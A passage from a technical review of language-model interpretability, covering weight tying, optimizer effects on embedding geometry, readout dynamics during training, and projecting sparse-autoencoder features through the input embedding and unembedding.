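In a tied model, the direct path from lookup to unembedding favours repetition. Without any layers, and ignoring normalization, the score for "cabinet" right after "cabinet" would be the dot product of that word's row with itself, which is the row's squared length. A word seldom follows itself, so something has to counteract this score. Press and Wolf found that tying damages word2vec, which has no layers between its two matrices. On one benchmark, the correlation between its word similarities and human judgments fell from 0.66 to 0.50. A language model's layers can cancel the unwanted score, but this moves the activation away from the row it started as.

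Tying also leaves the difference between adding and measuring directions in place. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, point out that using one matrix for both jobs doesn't make scoring the inverse of lookup. That would require each token's input vector to be

(W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ w_v

and not w_v itself. If the rows have mean zero, this vector points the same way as Cov(γ)⁻¹w_v, the counterpart that Park and colleagues' inner product gives. In the earlier worked example, the counterpart of (4, 1) was (0.25, 1). A tied model with the row (4, 1) instead adds (4, 1) to the stream when it reads the token and measures with the same vector when it scores the token. Tying does restrict the choice of coordinates, since stretching only W_U would break the tie. But it gives no reason to expect a residual decoder direction to be parallel to its matching readout feature.

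Gu and colleagues also report small misalignments between the input and output sides of tied models. These are hard to interpret, because the procedure they describe compares a matrix with itself, so it should give zero.

One of their experiments comes close to Jake Mendel's proposal to pretrain a model with a random W_E that never changes. They built models in which lookup and scoring are exact inverses. By default, the table of token vectors stayed at its random starting values, and training could adjust the embedding only through one d × d transform shared by all tokens. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, and each ended with a higher training loss than with ordinary tying (3.92 instead of 2.88 for the smallest). Learned relations between rows therefore seem to matter considerably. However, the experiment froze the input and output sides together, so we can't attribute the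 higher loss to W_E alone.

### Which job the shared matrix resembles

Press and Wolf suspected that the output role influences a shared, or tied, matrix more than the input role does. They computed the similarity of many word pairs within each matrix and correlated the results between matrices. For their large network, the tied matrix had a correlation of 0.77 with the untied output matrix and 0.45 with the untied input matrix. The correlation between the untied input and output matrices was only 0.16.

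Lopardo and colleagues made a similar comparison for transformers, using three pairs of existing models:

- OLMo-1B from February 2024, which is tied, and its July 2024 version, which is untied;
- GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is untied;
- Qwen3-4B, which is tied, and Qwen3-8B, which is untied.

The first two pairs were compared by the average cosine between each token's two rows. This was computed for the raw rows, after the best rotation of one matrix onto the other, and after the best linear map, which can also stretch. The Qwen3 models have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so they were compared by measures such as the share of a token's ten nearest neighbours that two matrices have in common.

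| Matrices compared | Raw cosine | After rotation | After linear map | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 | 45.5% |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 | 73.3% |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 49.6% |
| **Pythia and GPT-Neo** | | | | |
| Untied input and untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 | 61.1% |
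| Untied output and tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 | 40.8% |
| Untied input and tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 | 37.2% |
| **Qwen3** | | | | |
| Untied input and untied output | – | – | – | 36.6% |
| Untied output and tied | – | – | – | 71.0% |
| Untied input and tied | – | – | – | 36.6% |

#### What a fitted map achieves by chance

A fitted map produces a positive cosine even between two matrices of random numbers. Each column of the target matrix is a list of V numbers. The linear map approximates it with a combination of the other matrix's d columns. A random list has on average a share d/V of its squared length in the space those columns span, so the cosine after fitting is about

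√(d/V)

For OLMo-1B, with d = 2,048 and V of about 50,000, the chance level for a linear map is 0.20. A rotation has less freedom, so its chance level is about 0.85 √(d/V), or 0.17. If the Pythia comparison used only the 36,938 tokens that the two vocabularies share, its chance level for a linear map is 0.26. These figures assume that the rows have no direction in common. A large mean row in both matrices would raise the chance levels. Fitting the map on half the tokens and measuring the cosine on the other half would remove the advantage from overfitting.

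All the fitted cosines in the table are well above chance. The share of common neighbours needs little correction for chance, because two random matrices would have almost no neighbours in common.

#### How much of the difference is a change of frame

Raw cosines between two separately trained models are not very informative, because each model starts from different random weights and ends up with its own coordinates. The untied OLMo-1B's input and output matrices belong to the same model, but their raw cosine is also close to zero. Rotating one matrix to match the other raises it to 0.440, and also allowing stretching raises it to 0.574. Some of the difference between the two matrices therefore comes from their using different coordinates.

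The best linear map does not remove the rest. Squaring the cosine gives a rough estimate of the share of a typical row's squared length that the map recovers. That share is about a third for a cosine of 0.574 and 4% for the chance level.

A linear map changes the directions in an SAE's dictionary but not the sparse codes. Since the linear map recovered only a third, the two dictionaries probably differ in which tokens share features as well as in feature directions. However, some of the unrecovered part may be noise, and Lopardo and colleagues compared whole rows, not SAE features.

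The tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. For OLMo-1B, a rotation alone gives a cosine of 0.669, and allowing stretching adds only 0.05. Linear maps recover about half of the tied matrix's squared length from the untied output matrix and 28% from the untied input matrix. In Qwen3, the tied matrix shares no more neighbours with the untied input matrix than the untied output matrix does.

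Pythia and GPT-Neo fit the pattern less well. Under the fitted maps, GPT-Neo's shared matrix is closer to Pythia's output matrix than to its input matrix. But judged by tokens' close neighbours, Pythia's two matrices resemble each other more than either resembles GPT-Neo's. The models' different vocabularies and separate training runs may affect a token's close neighbours more than whether a matrix is used for input or output.

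None of the three pairs isolates the effect of tying. The OLMo models were trained on different versions of their data, and the Qwen3 models differ in size by a factor of two. Each model also has only one run, so we don't know how much two untied output matrices would differ between runs. If comparing those also gave about 0.72 after a linear map, the tied matrix would be as close to an untied output matrix as an untied matrix from another run is.

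### Why the output job has more influence

Suppose the model has final hidden state h after "The keys to the cabinet", and the next token is "are". The loss, −log p(are), has the following gradient for the unembedding row of token v:

∂L/∂w_v = (p(v) − y_v) h

where y_v is 1 for "are" and 0 for every other token. A training step moves the row for "are" toward h and every other row away from h, in proportion to its probability. The whole matrix changes at every step. Through the input job, a step changes only the rows of tokens that occur in the training text, and that gradient first has to pass back through all the layers. Press and Wolf concluded from the same kind of analysis that a tied matrix should develop much like an untied output matrix.

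Lopardo and colleagues retrained the tied OLMo-1B and separately measured the size of the gradients from the shared matrix's input and output uses. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output gradient made up about 70% of the total. The output matrix also changed faster than the input matrix in the untied model. After 20,000 steps, its rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input rows.

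To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they multiplied the input gradient by five throughout training. After 10,000 steps they compared the tied matrix with the untied model's matrices at the same step:

| Tied model | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradient × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both cosines moved slightly in the expected direction, and the gap between them shrank by an eighth, from 0.168 to 0.147. Because the cosines are measured after a rotation, the chance level is 0.17, and the match with the untied input is only slightly above that in both rows. At step 1,000, this match was 0.172 without scaling, which is no better than chance, so the tests that Lopardo and colleagues ran at that step with factors of 2 and 10 add little evidence.

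Gradient size has some influence on whether the input or output role dominates the shared matrix, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the balance of gradients determines which role dominates. But if the gradients otherwise kept their 70:30 ratio, multiplying the input part by five would make it about two thirds of the total, and the matrix still stayed much closer to the untied output matrix.

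The comparison also puts the input matrix at a disadvantage. Its rows start as random numbers that no other training run shares. After 20,000 steps, the untied input rows still had a cosine of 0.87 with their starting values. For a row of length 1, training could have added a component perpendicular to its starting value of only √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49, so a tied matrix that matched everything the input matrix had learned would reach a cosine of only about 0.5 with it. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the output matrix. At 10,000 steps the input matrix had presumably learned even less, and part of its low score reflects this. The problem should be smaller in finished models, since Pythia-1B's input and output rows had cosines of only 0.32 and 0.21 with their starting values by the end of training.

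### Early layers in tied models

If the shared matrix is better suited to scoring output tokens than to looking up input tokens, the first layers may have to work with less suitable vectors. Lopardo and colleagues looked for this effect with the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map and offset to each layer's activation before the logit lens. They measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's final ones in bits, where 0 means the two agree.

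| Models | Tied, at the first measurement | Untied, at the first measurement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | about 17 bits | about 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 25 bits | about 12 bits |

The tied model did worse in all three comparisons, though one might have expected it to do better because it starts with vectors from the same matrix that the lens uses for scoring. For the last two pairs, the gap narrowed until the curves began to meet around layer 10.

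The two largest values look suspicious. Assuming the usual direction of the divergence, a lens that gave every token the same probability would be at most log₂(V) bits from the final predictions, where V is the vocabulary size. This limit is about 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and 17.2 for Qwen3. A fully trained lens should do at least about as well, so the lenses for the tied models had probably not finished training. Lopardo and colleagues trained the tied and untied lenses for the same number of steps, so the gap may partly reflect that lenses for tied models take longer to fit. The OLMo result doesn't have this problem, but its gap is the smallest.

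At the first measurement, the lens is applied only to the current token's row, so it can at best predict which tokens usually follow that one. A high divergence there doesn't show that the first layer does less useful work. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for any early disadvantage. Multiplying the input gradient by five did not improve the tied model. Its perplexity was 36.6 instead of 35.7, and its benchmark results were mixed.

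### What a dictionary of a tied matrix describes

In a tied model, which uses one matrix for input and output, each feature of that matrix describes both what a token adds to the residual stream as input and how the model scores it as a possible next token. Qwen3.5-2B is tied, so the software-defect and mosquito features that He and colleagues found in the unembedding row for "bug" are also present in the vector that the layers receive when "bug" is an input token. Gemma-2-2B is also tied, so the plural-noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in its input embedding also help to score plural nouns as next tokens. Llama-3.1-8B is untied, so the same kind of feature describes only the input.

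Finding a feature in the shared matrix doesn't show that the model uses it for both input and output. To test this, a researcher can load the matrix as two separate copies and remove the feature from one of them. Removing it from the input copy changes what the layers receive but leaves the rows that score output tokens unchanged, while removing it from the output copy changes only those rows. A feature for plural nouns might affect verb agreement through the input copy and the choice between "key" and "keys" through the output copy.

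The alignment results suggest that the features of a tied matrix group tokens more as an unembedding would, so that words that can fill the same place in a sentence tend to share features. No direct comparison of SAEs on matched tied and untied models has confirmed this. Groups of spelling variants aren't evidence either way, because they appear with or without tying. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, the nearest neighbours of "run" in the input embedding were mostly forms such as "Run" and "run" with a leading space, in both tied and untied models.

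Row lengths in a tied matrix also resemble those in an untied output matrix. After 10,000 training steps, the untied OLMo-1B's input rows had similar lengths to one another. In both its output matrix and the tied matrix, row length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell. An SAE trained on the raw rows of a tied matrix would therefore give tokens in some frequency ranges more weight than others, even if it sampled every token equally often. Scaling each row to length 1, as He and colleagues do, prevents this.

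The two smallest Gemma 4 models get information about the current token from per-layer embeddings as well as from the tied matrix. Google DeepMind lists 400 million parameters for the main embedding of Gemma-4-E2B and 2,340 million for its per-layer embeddings, which supply additional token vectors inside the network. A dictionary of the tied matrix covers all the token vectors the model uses to score output tokens, but it misses what the per-layer embeddings add when the model processes input tokens.

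Residual-stream features need their own dictionary whether or not a model shares one matrix for input and output, but sharing may affect these features too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that the features' links to individual tokens change with depth differently in Gemma-2, which shares the matrix, than in Llama-3.1, which doesn't.

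## How learning rate, optimizer and training time change the readout

The output gradient described for tied models works the same way in an untied unembedding. At a position with final hidden state h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the row of token v by

Δw_v = η (y_v − p(v)) h

where y_v is 1 if v is the next token and 0 otherwise. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "are" does come next, its row moves by 0.8ηh. If "were" comes next instead, the row for "are" moves by −0.2ηh. Over the whole training text, these pushes cancel once

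average of y_v h = average of p(v) h

and from then on no small change to the row would improve the model's predictions of "are".

Tokens that follow similar contexts receive similar updates to their unembedding rows. "Are" and "have" both follow plural subjects, so both rows gain a component along whatever direction marks a plural subject in h. This is a likely origin of the plural-verb features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M's unembedding. But the size of each update also depends on the optimizer and the learning rate, so two models trained on the same text can end up with different rows.

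### Why Adam moves all the rows together

Adding up the changes to all rows at one position gives

Σ_v η (y_v − p(v)) h = η (1 − 1) h = 0

because exactly one token comes next and the probabilities sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean row where it started.

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency (the linear fits had an average R² of 0.85). For the same gradient, a token 100 times rarer than another therefore gets a step about 10 times as large.

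Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary gives "are" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.4 and a rare third token 0.1, and the next token is "are". The pushes on the three tokens' unembedding rows are +0.5h, −0.4h and −0.1h, which sum to zero. If Adam multiplies the rare token's step by 10, its push becomes −1.0h and the mean row moves by −0.3h.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose a fix, Coupled Adam, which replaces the separate averages with one average over the whole vocabulary, so all tokens have the same effective learning rate. The table compares the two optimizers on tied models. The drift is the length of the mean row divided by the average row length.

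| Model and training tokens | Drift, Adam | Drift, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M, 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

The optimizer changed the geometry of the rows far more than it changed the loss. In the first model, the correlation between a row's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 with Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the drift remaining under Coupled Adam comes from weight tying, because the gradients from the matrix's use as the input embedding don't have to sum to zero. They ran each of the two larger experiments only once.

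Subtracting the mean row before training an SAE removes the drift, and it doesn't change any probabilities in a model without a cap on its logits. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) follows the readout of several models through pretraining and finds that the mean row of the finished Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B is almost parallel to the direction along which the raw rows are largest overall. Much of what an SAE reconstructs from raw rows would thus lie along a direction that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Subtracting the mean doesn't undo Adam's other effect, which is to give rare tokens' rows larger steps for the same gradient.

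A higher learning rate increases the drift. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. With ordinary training, the mean row μ grew large at the higher rates. The average logit is h · μ, so the logits can grow with μ until rounding errors matter. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds its logit to 128, the probability becomes 0.091.

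Stollenwerk and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the mean row after every training step. In their largest untied model, the loss averaged over the seven learning rates exceeded the best loss by 0.41 with ordinary training and by 0.06 with centring. The offset that an SAE user removes afterwards can therefore affect training, even though it would make no difference in exact arithmetic.

### When gradient descent lines up the two spaces

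Stretching the rows and shrinking the hidden states to match leaves every logit unchanged, so the loss can't favour one frame over another. Gradient descent can. Let a be a difference between two rows, such as "queen" minus "king", and b the difference between two hidden states, one from a context about a woman and one from a context about a man. To tell the contexts apart, the model needs a large a · b. If it minimizes exp(−a · b), each step changes the two vectors by

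a → a + s b and b → b + s a

where s is the learning rate times exp(−a · b). Adding and subtracting these equations gives

a + b → (1 + s)(a + b) and a − b → (1 − s)(a − b)

Each gradient step lengthens the sum of the two vectors and shortens their difference, so the vectors turn toward each other. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and s = 0.1, one step gives (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.2. Gradient descent from this starting point moves toward a parallel pair, even though many other pairs have an equally large dot product and a smaller cosine.

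Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this effect in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model of language, every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

A context that makes clear that the gender is male should give "queen" a probability of zero. The softmax can't produce an exact zero from finite logits, so gradient descent keeps increasing the difference between the unembedding rows for "king" and "queen" forever. Jiang and colleagues prove that if only the rows train, the differences for all word pairs that vary in the concept become parallel in the limit. If the rows and hidden states train together, and start at right angles with equal lengths, the row differences also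 become parallel to the difference between the hidden states.

They also describe a second route to parallel row differences, which doesn't depend on the optimizer. Suppose the log-odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then h · (w_queen − w_king) and h · (w_woman − w_man) are equal for all these hidden states, so the two row differences can differ only in directions orthogonal to these states. This argument concerns only the rows, not whether they match a direction among the hidden states.

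The proof for matched directions rests on strong assumptions. It covers one concept at a time, and its loss includes only the comparisons with zero probability. It also treats hidden states as free parameters, whereas a real model computes them in its layers, and it describes the limit of infinite training on the full dataset.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues dropped some of these assumptions and still found an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 between matching row and state differences. The pattern was similar with Adam. They then tested LLaMA-2-7B on translated book passages, which supply the pairs of contexts that Park and colleagues had found hard to collect. The average difference between French and Spanish hidden states had higher absolute cosines with the row directions for matching concepts than with those for unrelated ones, but the values were well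 below those in the simulations. Absolute cosines don't show whether the directions point the same way or opposite ways.

This result suggests that raw cosines in a trained model carry some information about meaning, even though a change of frame could alter all of them. It may also explain why the ordinary inner product worked fairly well for Park and colleagues on LLaMA-2. But the theory gives no cosine threshold for matching a residual feature to a readout feature.

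### When the rows acquire their structure

*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (2025) follows the input and output matrices of two untied models across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, Papadimitriou and Prince computed the distances between words within a matrix and correlated them with distances from another source, such as human similarity ratings. This method can compare two matrices without aligning their coordinates.

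| Structure in Pythia-12B | When it develops |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of word similarity | Near its final level within about 10,000 of 143,000 steps |
| Part of speech and verb class | Peaks around 15% of training, then settles slightly lower |
| Frequency rank | Rises gradually throughout training |
| Agreement between the input and output matrices | Peaks around 15% of training, then falls |

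Semantic and syntactic structure develops at similar times in W_E and W_U, but the two matrices never agree closely. An SAE trained on each could find features for verbs and still divide the verbs differently. Agreement is higher for frequent words, so comparing the matrices on common tokens would overstate their similarity over the whole vocabulary.

Pythia's input matrix also captures a different kind of meaning from older word vectors such as GloVe. Some of the human ratings score similarity, as between "car" and "truck", separately from relatedness, as between "car" and "road". At the end of training, distances in Pythia's input matrix correlated at 0.56 with the similarity ratings and 0.21 with the relatedness ratings, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe. Features of Pythia's embedding are therefore more likely to group words of the same kind than words on the same topic.

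Papadimitriou and Prince also divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. By the end of training, only the top 100 had lost all resemblance to their random starting arrangement. An SAE that weights every token equally therefore trains mostly on rows that still contain some random noise, which has no shared structure to learn. Longer training helps some rare words. After step 20,000, the pairs whose vectors moved closest together were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits". An SAE trained on an earlier checkpoint might put such a pair under separate features.

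He and colleagues looked for word categories in the unembedding of Pythia-160M. For each of 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained a linear classifier on two thirds of the rows and tested it on the rest. The median balanced accuracy was 0.499 at the start of the model's training and 0.874 at the end. For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. When they kept spelling variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split, the final median was 0.841, so recognizing variants explains only a small part of the result.

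These gains come much earlier than the peaks in Papadimitriou and Prince's data. The studies used models of very different sizes. Also, a classifier can succeed with a single direction that separates animals from everything else, while distances depend on how all the words are arranged.

### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

To see which features change during training, He and colleagues fit a single dictionary to every row of W_U at 32 checkpoints. Features from a separate SAE at each checkpoint would be harder to compare, because each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily and even two SAEs trained on the same data learn partly different ones.

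Let x_v(t) be the row of token v at checkpoint t, after centring and scaling. The encoder adds up evidence from all the checkpoints to give one code per token:

z_v = Σ_t [ E(t) x_v(t) + b(t) ]

Each checkpoint has its own decoder directions d_f(t). The reconstruction is

x̂_v(t) = c(t) + Σ_f z_{v,f} d_f(t)

where the sum includes only features whose contribution z_{v,f} ‖d_f(t)‖ exceeds a learned threshold θ_f. Here E(t) holds the encoder weights, while b(t) and c(t) are learned offsets.

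Suppose "are" has a coefficient of 2 for some feature, and the threshold is 0.5. If the feature's direction has length 0.1 at step 64, the contribution is 0.2 and the feature is inactive. If the length has grown to 0.6 by step 1,000, the contribution is 1.2 and the feature is active. The feature has the same number at every step, so a researcher can plot its growth.

Because the code is fixed, the dictionary can represent a whole group's direction growing, turning or vanishing, but not one token gradually becoming a stronger member of the group than the others. It also needs 3.22 billion parameters for Pythia-1B. The four main dictionaries explain 81% to 92% of the variance in the rows, using about 1% to 2% of their features for each row.

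To find out when the readout changes most, He and colleagues combined six measures, including how much the feature directions change in length and how far they rotate. They scored each stretch of training against a control in which they shifted each measure in time independently, so a high score requires several kinds of change at once.

| Model | Window with the strongest result | p |
|---|---|---|
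| Pythia-160M | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Steps 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 |

The Pythia window covers 0.4% to 1.1% of training. It appeared in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted, which varied in width, sparsity setting and random seed. The OLMo window comes at a similar point, 1% to 3% through OLMo's main pretraining phase, but a p-value of 0.12 is too high to rule out chance.

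The histories of individual features are less reliable, because they depend partly on which checkpoints the dictionary includes. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of the features peak early and then decay. That share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onward.

### Information that the readout does not yet express

At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher score than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Applying the final checkpoint's unembedding to the same hidden state gives "are" the higher score. The wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information about the subject's number.

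He and colleagues measured this with linear probes, classifiers trained to predict the subject's number from the hidden state. A probe can use any direction in that state, but the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends only on the state's dot product with w_are − w_is. Suppose plural subjects give the state (1, 1) and singular subjects give (−1, 1). A probe can separate them perfectly by the first number. If w_are − w_is is (0, −0.5), both states score −0.5 and the model always picks "is". Once the difference has changed to (1, −0.5), the plural state scores 0.5 and the singular state −1.5, so the model picks the right verb for both.

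On 320 such prompts in Pythia-6.9B, the accuracies were:

| | Step 512 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Model's own readout | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best readout from another intermediate checkpoint | 0.49 | – |

Before training, the probe scored 0.60, so the model had learned most of this information by step 512. At that step, an SAE on the hidden states could in principle find a feature for plural subjects that didn't usefully affect the choice of verb. But a lagging readout doesn't fully explain the third row. If only the readout had lagged, some later readout should have done better on the same hidden states. None of the intermediate ones did, so the hidden states must have needed to change too.

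Some gaps between the probe and the readout last until the end of training. For prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the finished model is always right, but the model's readout ranks the correct verb above the incorrect one only 75% of the time. For number comparisons, the gap is harder to interpret because a probe scores 0.86 or more even on the untrained model.

### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

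To separate the two causes, He and colleagues scored hidden states from checkpoint t with the unembedding of checkpoint s:

logit(v) = h(t) · w_v(s)

Early in training, the readout lags behind the hidden states. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's own readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats per token for hidden states from step 256, and by 0.15 for those from step 512. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms.)

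The result was different for English, which made up only 2.3% of the tested tokens but about 97% of the training text. For English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss on step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and the best available swap lowered it by only 0.05. The lag may therefore mostly affect tokens that the model had rarely seen, although the experiment can't separate the effects of language, script and frequency.

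Swapping readouts between checkpoints also changes both the content of the readout and its coordinate frame, so a swap alone can't separate their effects. On the agreement prompts, Pythia-1B's states at step 1,000 gave the right answer 80.0% of the time with their own readout and 92.5% of the time with the final readout. When He et al. rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible across all rows, its accuracy on these states fell to 56.6%.

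The drop suggests that the direction for number stayed roughly in place after step 1,000, and that the fitted rotation turned the readout away from it. If training had only rotated the whole coordinate system, undoing that rotation should have helped. The rotation was fitted to about 50,000 rows at once, while this test depends only on the difference between two of them.

Another experiment supports this reading. He and colleagues used the dictionary's version of the final readout to find the eight features that contributed most to choosing the right verb. Removing those features lowered accuracy on step-1,000 states from 0.900 to 0.487, while removing eight comparable random features gave an accuracy of 0.931. They then removed the eight directions from the hidden states themselves, which took away at most 1% of a state's length. The accuracy of the step-1,000 readout fell from 0.781 to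 0.500, so it already relied on some of the same directions as the final readout.

Aligning two sets of vectors with a fitted rotation can improve the average match but spoil the one direction that matters. The results on Wikipedia text, which depend on many tokens, held up better, since the same readout remained the best match for the step-256 and step-512 states after rotation.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

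All of these comparisons use models that had already been trained. For a controlled test, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, with the same starting weights and text order. Three runs differed only in the learning rate of W_U. In the fourth, they halved the warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step with the largest change in feature lengths | Final validation loss |
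|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × baseline | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4 × baseline | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| Baseline, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

Quadrupling the learning rate made the features peak in half as many steps, as expected if they peak once the sum of the learning rates over all steps reaches a fixed value. During a linear warmup, the learning rate at step n is proportional to n, so the sum grows with n². Quadrupling the rate therefore brings the sum to the same value in half as many steps.

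By the same reasoning, halving the warmup should move the peak from step 64 to about step 45. The only checkpoints in this range were at steps 32 and 64, so the experiment could easily have missed such a shift. The unchanged peak in the last row is therefore only weak evidence that warmup doesn't matter.

The faster readout lowered the loss early in training. After 0.27 billion tokens, the run with the highest readout learning rate had a loss 1.20 nats below the baseline and 2.08 nats below the slowest run, but by the end all four runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. The gap between probes and outputs also closed sooner. In the slowest run, replacing the step-256 readout with the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 states by 0.91 nats, while in the fastest run each checkpoint's own readout gave the lowest loss.

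Runs with similar losses ended with different readout matrices. The average row length was 1.85 in the fastest run and 0.93 in the slowest, while the gain of the final normalization was smaller where the rows were longer. Since the logits depend on the gain multiplied by the rows, some of this difference is only in how the runs split the scale between the two. Anyone comparing readout features across such runs should therefore fold the gain into the rows first.

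He and colleagues trained each condition only once, though they fitted three dictionaries to each run and got the same median peak every time. W_U also held an unusually large share of the models' parameters, about 42% compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, and training stopped before the learning rate fell noticeably. The dictionaries cover only the readout, so it is unknown whether a faster readout also changes the residual features. Training SAEs on the activations of the same runs would show whether it does, and He and colleagues have released the checkpoints.

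## Reading residual features through the input embedding and the unembedding

Researchers can link a residual feature to tokens by comparing its encoder direction with the rows of the input embedding W_E and its decoder direction with the rows of the unembedding W_U. This does not require training a second dictionary.

### Two projections, two lists of tokens

Let e be a feature's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. Liu and Deng compute two scores for every token v:

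input projection(v) = e · W_E[v]

output projection(v) = normalize(d) · w_v

If "freezer" has a high input projection, the starting vector for "freezer" pushes the feature toward being active.

The output projection applies the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction instead of to an activation. If "cold" scores high, the feature directly raises the logit of "cold" when it is active.

The two lists can contain different tokens. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active in text about business and competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A two-dimensional untied model can have such a feature even if the encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0):

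| Token | Row of W_E | Row of W_U | Input projection | Output projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trade" | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| "war" | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| "lamp" | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The table leaves out the normalization, which here would multiply all the output scores by the same number. In a tied model, equal encoder and decoder directions would produce the same list twice. But a tied model can also have this feature if the directions differ. For example, if the rows of W_E serve as both the input embedding and the unembedding, an encoder direction of (1, 0) and a decoder direction of (0, 1) give the scores in the table.

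Changing the frame does not change the rankings in either projection, as long as the normalization's gain is applied once. However, the input projection leaves out whatever earlier layers have added to the token's starting vector, and the output projection leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. The input projection should therefore be most reliable in early layers and the output projection in late ones.

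### Looking beyond the top ten tokens

Projecting features through the unembedding is the older of the two methods. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied it to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and examined each feature's scores across the vocabulary. For many features, the scores roughly formed a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. The scores of "prediction features" have a heavy right tail, and these features promote a recognizable set of tokens, such as numbers or verbs of one form. The scores of "partition features" have two humps, because these features promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

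A list of top tokens can misrepresent such features. Judging by its top tokens, one feature seemed to promote two-letter capitalized tokens with a leading space. Bloom and Lin compared its scores with a set of 2,775 all-capitals tokens and found that it promoted all-capitals tokens in general. They borrowed this test from genetics, where researchers check whether a known set of genes ranks unusually high in a sample. The results depend on which tokens are in each set. The highest-scoring feature promoted verbs ending in "-ing", but the automatic tagger had also put "Viking" and "String" in the set of these verbs, and the feature did not promote those.

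GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its unembedding, which made it hard for Bloom and Lin to interpret a feature that promoted girls' names. The feature was most active on the second piece of a split name, such as "ole" in "Carole", and it was also active on the single token "Carol". Because the matrix is shared, a high score for "Carol" could mean that the feature predicts the name or that the name's own vector contains the feature.

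### How many features have coherent tokens

Liu and Deng applied both projections to every layer of three models, using two public collections of residual SAEs: Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. They call a feature "semantic" if its scores pass three criteria:

- The ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings, measured by how many letters one must change to turn one into another.
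- The embeddings of these ten tokens have a high average cosine similarity.
- A softmax over the 100 highest scores has low entropy, so a few tokens stand out.

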